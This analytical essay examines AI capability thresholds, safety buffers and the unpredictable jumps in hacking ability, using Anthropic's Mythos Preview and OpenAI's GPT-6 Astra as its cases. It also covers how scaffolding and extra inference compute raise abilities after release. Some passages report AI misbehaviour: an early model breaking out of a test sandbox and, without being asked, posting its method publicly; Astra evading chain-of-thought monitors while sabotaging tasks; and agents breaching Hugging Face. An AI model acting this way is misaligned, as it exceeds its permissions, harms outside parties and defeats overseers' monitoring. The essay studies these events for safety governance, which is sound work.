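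Anthropic's next model did not continue the faster trend. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was about 1 point above the earlier trend line by Anthropic's calculation, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributed the jump to Mythos Preview's larger size. Anthropic attributes it to research advances that it keeps secret and says its staff made without much help from AI. On either explanation, the extra progress came in one model, and Anthropic could not have predicted from earlier scores how large the gain would be.

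The results from the two indices are more consistent than they seem. Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below Epoch's trend line when it came out, so Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI. This catching up matters for judging whether AI as a whole sped up, but not for Anthropic's own tests, which compare a new model with the company's previous ones.

### What a developer's own tests see

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, models set a new overall record 17 times after GPT-4. The median step between records was just under 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress at the current rate. This fits with The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports that a model typically kept first place for about seven weeks. The two largest steps came in a row, with OpenAI's first reasoning models. The record rose by 6.6 points with o1-mini, released on the same day as the slightly weaker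 o1-preview, and by another 6.0 with o1.

But those steps compare each record with the best model from any company. A developer sees larger ones, because its rivals' releases don't fill the gaps between its own. The same data give the following steps between each developer's own successive records:

| Developer, first model counted | Median step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 2.3 points | 7.6 points, GPT-4o to o1-mini |
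| Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 3.0 points | 7.5 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.5 points | 8.4 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Since 2024, the largest step for each of the three leading developers equals about six or seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic saw a similar rise with Mythos Preview, about 8 points on its own scale, so that jump was large but not unprecedented.

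These figures are rough. The 90 percent interval for a recent model is about 6 points wide, three times the median step, and Epoch AI notes that scores shift as new results come in. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. How the steps rank by size is therefore more informative than their exact sizes. The largest steps came when companies changed how they trained their models. Epoch AI likewise found that the faster progress since 2024 began around when reasoning models appeared, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

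### How steady progress produces a sudden result

The Last Ones shows how a modest gain in general ability can turn failure into success. Suppose a model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. It completes all 32 steps with probability

$$P = p^{32}$$

and gets through

$$E = \frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

steps on average.

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Attacks completed |
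|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

A rise of eight percentage points in the success rate at each step turns an attack that almost always fails into one that succeeds about half the time. A graph of completed attacks would make the model seem to have acquired a new ability, even though a graph of the average number of steps completed would show steady improvement.

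The same formulas roughly fit AISI's results. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to 95.3 percent success at each step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to 97.6 percent. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have completed about 2 attacks in 10, and Mythos Preview 4 or 5. Opus 4.6 actually completed none, and Mythos Preview completed 3. Chance could explain both shortfalls, but one would also expect them if the later steps were harder than the earlier ones.

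The steps do not succeed or fail independently. A model can often retry after a mistake, so its success at a step depends on how much computation it may use. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. In a defended network, an early mistake might also alert someone and make every later step fail.

For a safety buffer, the failure of independence that matters most occurs when one step requires a skill the model lacks. Suppose the model succeeds 99 percent of the time at each of 31 steps in an attack, but only 5 percent of the time at the remaining one. It then completes about 4 percent of attacks. If it learns the missing skill and raises its success rate on that step to 60 percent, it completes about 44 percent, with no other change. Evaluators tracking the average number of steps completed would have had no warning of this jump, because the model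 was already completing almost all of them.

Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. According to Anthropic, almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could apparently recognise these bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them. In an earlier trial, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so very reliably. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real software, the score rose much less, from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview.

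### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden abilities for years before this. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, a task on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, an alert threshold would be of little use, because there would be no partial ability to detect.

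Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from how researchers scored answers. A five-digit answer to a sum counts as wrong if any digit is wrong, so a model's score is roughly its probability of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. The 32-step calculation is the same argument applied to hacking.

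Later work has complicated this answer. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks, only some of the copies learned the ability. The proportion that learned it grew smoothly with size, but training just one model of each size could still show an abrupt jump. A company usually trains only one flagship model at a time. If the same thing happens at that scale, a test that finds no dangerous ability may reflect only chance in that training run, and a similar run could produce the ability.

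Schaeffer and colleagues are right about how to look for a warning, but their argument doesn't mean the jump is harmless. An attacker who takes over a network does damage, while one who gets halfway may do very little, so an all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the danger. A developer should therefore base its capability threshold on completed attacks and its alert threshold on partial progress. On The Last Ones, an alert threshold based on completed attacks would not have been reached until Mythos Preview, while one set at half the steps would have been reached two months earlier, by Opus 4.6. Developers would still need to test the hardest steps separately, since a model with a high average can still lack a single skill.

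### Uneven progress across domains

METR's 50 percent time horizon, a measure on which many forecasts depend, can't show whether the jump to Claude Mythos Preview was small or enormous. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, at about 12 hours, which is more than double. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks are too short to measure a longer one. That lower bound implies an increase of only 0.4 of a doubling over Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the jump on Anthropic's index into 2.9 doublings, which would mean a horizon of 87 hours.

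Mathematics scores rose even faster by some measures. The best model scored about 5 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level problems, when the set launched in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. Over those fourteen months, the trend line of Epoch's general index rose at its usual rate, by about 16 points. Percentage scores exaggerate the suddenness because they can only move between 0 and 100. But a developer whose threshold depended on such problems would have had little more than a year between the best model solving almost none of them and solving almost all.

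Progress was uneven even within hacking. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build a way to exploit it, and Epoch AI sees a clear jump only in building exploits. Severe flaws reported by 21 major organisations in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 average by 262 percent, but much of the increase could come from more searching, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AI's ability to find flaws may therefore have reached a dangerous level earlier, with less notice, while the difficulty of exploiting them still held attackers back.

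Mythos Preview was perhaps two or three months ahead on Epoch's general index and seven months ahead on its hacking index. A company that decides when to test by looking at general progress can miss this difference. A developer needs a separate estimate for each danger it has promised to guard against.

### How much a buffer must absorb

The buffer formula assumes that a model is on trend when the developer tests it. If the model is $J$ months ahead of trend, the buffer must also cover those months, just as if the safeguards took $J$ months longer. The table below uses AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the ten months from the earlier example for the test interval, testing and safeguards, and a capability threshold of 40 hours. It assumes that a lead in months on an index means the same lead in time horizon, and it leaves out gains after release.

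| Lead over the trend | Where it comes from | Buffer needed | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Steady growth | 2.1 doublings | about 9 hours |
| 1.4 months | o1, the largest lead on the general index | 2.4 doublings | about 7 hours |
| 5 months | Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index | 3.2 doublings | about 4 hours |
| 7 months | Mythos Preview on the hacking index | 3.6 doublings | about 3 hours |
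| 13 months | Upper end of the hacking estimate | 4.9 doublings | about 80 minutes |

Seven months, which adds 1.5 doublings to the buffer, is a reasonable figure to plan with for hacking. It is a central estimate for one real model, and nobody knows how often such models will appear. A cautious developer would plan for 13 months, which adds 2.8 doublings, but its alarm would then go off so early that the developer might as well start building the safeguards immediately.

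METR's measurements allow a rough test of these numbers. Suppose a company had promised safeguards for models with a 40-hour horizon, and Mythos Preview was above that level, which is likely according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. An alarm set at a 9-hour horizon would have gone off with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview was announced. Two months would have been too short for one month of testing and three months of building. If the company had planned for a jump and set the alarm at 3 hours, it would have gone off by November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. That would have left more than four months, just enough to have the safeguards ready.

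Anthropic got its warning before release and responded by limiting Mythos Preview to vetted users, which gave it more time to prepare for releasing models to the public. Because it had vetted the users, it ran classifiers to monitor for misuse but did not let them block requests. It planned to block most dangerous requests in models for the public. Limiting the release did not address any risk from the weeks when staff and some outside testers were already using earlier versions. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a closed computer environment and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

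More frequent testing can reduce how much a model's capabilities grow between tests. A developer that tests a model during training, while it is still weaker, may find a dangerous ability before it fully develops. Anthropic used to require testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute for this purpose, but it dropped the rule six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview.

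## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds: from High to Critical in seven months

Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI found that it might have a comparably dangerous model, called Astra. OpenAI had set two thresholds for hacking ability in April 2025, High and Critical. It launched its first High model on 5 February 2026 and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI had outlined safeguards for High in advance, but for Critical it had promised only to stop development until it had decided on safeguards.

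### What the two thresholds required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy, defines both thresholds. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws.

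A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to create, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened (well-protected) critical systems. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

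For a High model, OpenAI promised stronger security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. Examples in an appendix included training the model to refuse, monitoring its users and restricting access to people OpenAI trusts. For a Critical model, OpenAI also promised adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. It had not yet written a standard for those safeguards, and it committed to "halt further development" until it had one. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

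The framework required tests before each major release and before the internal use of agents substantially more capable than earlier ones. If OpenAI's forecasts suggested that a model could be dangerous while still in development, the company would also choose a checkpoint to test during that period. The framework no longer included the 2023 aim of testing each time compute doubled.

### Advance notice of High

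The first threshold worked much as its designers intended. OpenAI tracked hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the warning on 10 December, eight weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High at launch.

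| Date | What OpenAI announced | Days from first High launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Coming models could be High | 57 before |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex launches, treated as High | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra might be Critical | 183 |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | 208 |
| 3 September 2026 | Release of Astra begins | 210 |

OpenAI gave no comparable public warning for Critical. Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was still rated High in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. It told the public promptly, but Astra may already have passed the threshold by then.

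### The evidence that Astra was Critical

By the time OpenAI tested Astra, the tests it had used for High were no longer informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company retired its capture-the-flag exercises and a second benchmark because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Near-maximum scores can show that a model has passed High, but not how far it is from Critical.

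One of the replacements, ExploitBench, had the same problem. Astra scored 100 percent on this public benchmark of 41 known flaws, even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training, inflating its score. *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the Critical finding, describes a newer internal set of 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

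OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to hack a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to compromise the public version. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

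Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

This makes the Critical rating less clear-cut than OpenAI's announcement suggests. The definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts reported success against two, and the outside testers reported no success against any system they considered fully hardened. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", and Irregular did report serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Still, OpenAI probably could have argued for keeping Astra at High. Its choice of Critical is some evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

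### What the alarm set off

On 7 August OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted staff, who were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation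 it covered.

When OpenAI released Astra publicly, it at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with attacks. In tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added separate classifiers to guard against misuse and extended the monitoring it used internally to customers' agents.

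One of these safeguards was getting weaker as the model improved. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the internal monitors while sabotaging a task, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, so it may have fewer occasions to evade the monitors. But the monitors are meant to catch a misbehaving model, so they should still work when the model tries to evade them.

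### The missing standard for Critical

OpenAI had not updated its framework when it confirmed that Astra was Critical. The 1 September announcement links to the April 2025 version, whose only specific instruction for a Critical model is to halt. OpenAI halted only partially, continuing some training and evaluation of Astra throughout August under the new controls.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Until 1 September it had found only that Astra might be Critical, a point Help Net Security also stressed in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. The framework called for extra safeguards, not a halt, when OpenAI had only forecast that a model would become Critical. OpenAI had those safeguards by the time it made its finding, and it could argue that the measures it described that day were the missing standard.

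That argument has a weakness, because the announcement gives aims but no measurable level of protection. For instance, safeguards must "robustly" prevent malicious users from developing certain exploits and "rapidly" detect and contain dangerous behaviour by the model itself. It would be hard to show from these words that a future model had failed.

OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. It had also restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Perhaps both judgments needed the same three and a half weeks of work. But a company that can choose when to declare a model Critical can also avoid the halt that the declaration would require. Anthropic had identified a similar incentive in its own policy.

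### Whether seven months was enough

OpenAI could have used High as its alert threshold for Critical and started writing the Critical standard in February, which would have given it 183 days before the alarm over Astra.

Whether six months of warning is enough depends mostly on how often OpenAI tests. In the earlier example, with checkpoints six months apart, the developer needed ten months of warning, so six would fall well short. With monthly checkpoints, the developer would need only five, and one that started in February would have had about a month to spare. The gap between the two levels was therefore long enough to be useful, even at the pace of 2026. OpenAI improved its safeguards against hacking with each launch after February, but it published no Critical standard in that time.

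These dates measure the gap between the levels only roughly, because GPT-5.3-Codex was already available on the first date, while Astra was still in development on the second. OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.3-Codex for some time before launching it in February, so its models may have taken longer than seven months to go from High to Critical.

In practice, OpenAI's buffer for Critical was close to zero. The 27-day delay between the alarm and the start of the release made up for this for customers, but not for Astra's earlier development, because OpenAI had already trained and tested Astra under controls it no longer considered sufficient. OpenAI has not said when Astra first became capable enough to count as Critical, so outsiders can't tell whether it then spent days or months under those controls.

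Suppose that 27 days is enough to test a model and install the safeguards, and that OpenAI checks its models every month. The buffer then has to cover 57 days. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking, that is only 0.4 of a doubling, which puts the alarm at about three-quarters of the Critical level. Also allowing for a jump as large as the seven months estimated for Mythos Preview would lower the alarm to about a quarter of that level.

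But twenty-seven days is probably too short a lead time to plan with. OpenAI built on safeguards it had been developing since February, and it had begun strengthening its internal controls in July, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The work was still unfinished when the release began, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

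### How much credit the framework deserves

Supporters of capability thresholds can point to the sacrifices OpenAI made before it was sure of the danger. It stopped some of the work on its most advanced model, delayed parts of the release, and gave up computation it could have used for research, all because of a finding it could easily have called inconclusive. The definition of Critical had been public for more than a year, which would have made the evidence awkward to ignore.

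The break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI had already responded to the break-in by pausing some training and tightening its controls. According to the system card, the possible Critical rating came soon afterwards and led to further measures. The clearest effect was on monitoring. OpenAI was already extending monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August, it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says the possible rating also led it to pause non-compliant Astra work and encrypt the model's weights.

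The less favourable reading is that OpenAI wrote the response after the threshold had been met and then judged its own work. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can act without consulting the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers contributed evidence on Astra, but none could block its release.

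Critics had seen this problem well before Astra. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organised than the old one, but did not consider it much of a commitment because the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. There is also a dispute about who was left to apply the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month before the alarm. OpenAI says the team remains.

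Both readings are partly right. The framework, or at least the attention it attracted, probably delayed Astra and improved its safeguards. But it did not ensure that OpenAI had a response ready, which was the purpose of setting the threshold in advance. A short delay and restricted access protected the public, and OpenAI could arrange both quickly because the model was on its own computers and not yet for sale.

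### The framework after Astra

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed an approach "that builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It was now concerned about developing and testing powerful models inside the company, and promised a new framework combining safeguards for training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to both the break-in and the finding about Astra.

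OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, but it has published parts of what one might contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

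By 18 November OpenAI had added reviews at more stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in closed environments, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. The review before internal deployment could close part of the gap that Astra exposed, because it comes earlier than a review before release. OpenAI still decides whether a model passes. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

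On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, its second model rated Critical, which specialises in finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for authorised security work. The release came within about two months of OpenAI confirming its first Critical model, and the company had apparently still not published a general standard for what makes such a release safe enough.

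At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before progressing beyond each capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first threshold to depend on how reliably people can monitor a model. That reliability had declined with Astra. OpenAI also complained that it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards.

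## Gains after release: scaffolding and inference compute on the ARC-AGI tests

On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software around a model that gives it memory and tools) and 99.9 percent with another, with no change to its parameters. In the buffer inequality, $G$ is the ability that people get out of a model after its developer has tested it. The ARC-AGI tests give some idea of how large $G$ can be, because outsiders run the same finished models on them with very different software.

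### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares a model's moves with those of human players, so Astra's 62.7 percent is not the share of games it finished.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

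The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains almost none of the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Much of Astra's work in the Standard harness apparently went into rederiving conclusions it had already reached.

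The gap doesn't show that Astra improved over time or that it is far ahead of its predecessor. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used both settings, so customers had this ability before the higher score was measured. The Standard harness is a fair way to compare companies, but a developer checking a model against a capability threshold should use the higher score because it is closer to what users can get.

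Claude Opus 5 is a better example of a gain that outsiders added. It scored 30.16 percent with the Standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for the same model with an open-source harness that let it search a log of past moves and write its own programs. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The higher score is the harness developer's own figure, apparently from the public games, while the official score is for games that ARC Prize does not publish. The public games were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by nearly enough to explain a 70-point difference.

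### One researcher's system on ARC-AGI-2

In the older test, ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9 percent, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. Johan Land, an independent researcher, combined three models that were already available, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without training one of his own.

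| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's combination | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high reasoning | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement system by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land's comparison has no score for Gemini 3 Preview alone. His system beat its strongest component, GPT-5.2, by 20 points and cost about 20 times as much per task. Some of that cost came from failed requests to OpenAI's servers, and his own run on the public tasks cost about half as much. Spending alone doesn't explain the result, since Deep Think cost twice as much as Land's system and did far worse.

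He spent several months building the method on earlier models, then switched to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the month OpenAI released it, and submitted the system on 15 December. Because the scaffold already existed, the gain was available almost as soon as the model was.

The advantage may also have been short-lived. Land notes that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expects the advantage of any fixed combination to shrink as single models improve. On this view, scaffolding mostly gives people early access to abilities that single models will soon have. That is still a serious problem for a safety commitment if its safeguards are not due until those models arrive.

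### Where the extra ability comes from

Tools and scaffolds help most when they supply something the test left out, such as memory in the case of ARC-AGI-3. When the evaluator's scaffold is adequate, a better one may add nothing. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither of these specialised coding tools beat METR's default scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the defaults is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.

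A user can also let the model work for longer on each task. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and all of them kept improving. But the gains eventually grew no faster than the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added no more than the one before. Past some point, starting again brought more improvement than continuing the same run.

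Making many attempts helps only if the system can pick out the right answer. In Land's system, the three models produced up to 29 candidate answers per task by reasoning in text, looking at pictures of the grids, or writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then acted as judges, reading all the reasoning and choosing two answers, the number the test allows. On the public tasks, at least one candidate was right for 86 percent of the test grids, and the system got 77 percent. The judges solved seven more grids than a majority vote would have. For one of those grids, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the ten models it covered also often produced a good answer but failed to identify it.

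Selection is much easier in hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure is lower. Still, a developer that reports a 5 percent success rate has not shown that the attack is infeasible.

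The last method, fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters, so it requires either access to the weights or a provider that offers it as a service. It costs little compared with the original training. A developer can use it to teach a model a narrow skill or how to judge candidate answers.

### The gain measured as training compute

A gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with one on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute $C$ and given an enhancement scores the same as an unenhanced model trained with compute $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means the enhancement improves the score as much as using five times the training compute would.

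Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Search engine, calculator and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Agent that searches over possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
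| Trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

At the time, Anthropic's policy had a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. A single enhancement with a fivefold gain would have used up almost all of that buffer in the domain where the enhancement works.

These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from papers whose authors had reason to choose tests on which their methods did well. A high estimate can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined enhancements are worth less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to tell. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so outsiders can no longer add those gains. The estimates are now useful mainly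 as evidence that cheap methods were once worth 10 to 100 times more training compute, and that developers could easily miss these gains in testing.

### Larger budgets in hacking tests

The best recent measurements come from hacking tasks, on which the UK's AISI has varied the number of tokens a model may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

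AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect in time horizons. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80 percent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. Across models released over the past year, the trend in horizons is also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time came from tests at the smaller budget. If the same ratio applied, the doubling time at the larger budget would be about 2.9 months.

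Models need more tokens for longer tasks. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. A test capped at 50 million tokens would therefore have trouble detecting a model that had reached the 40-hour threshold used in the earlier examples.

Gains may differ for other dangers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, using deliberately simple methods so that the results would be a lower bound. Larger compute budgets greatly improved results in hacking, mathematics and some software tasks, and newer models usually reached higher scores with them, but on a set of medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its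 own work, for instance by running code. A model coaching a novice through laboratory work gets slow and unreliable feedback, so $G$ is probably smaller for biological weapons than for hacking, although one medical benchmark is weak evidence for this.

### Ord's argument about governance

The philosopher Toby Ord saw early that this would cause trouble for rules based on training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from reports that larger training runs were bringing disappointing gains while OpenAI's first reasoning model improved with more inference compute. He suggests a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute:

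$$\log_{10} C_{\text{effective}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{training}} + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

where $k$ is the factor by which inference compute rises. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with almost $10^{27}$. A law that regulates only models above $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ would miss it. Adding inference to the threshold is awkward, because the law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself.

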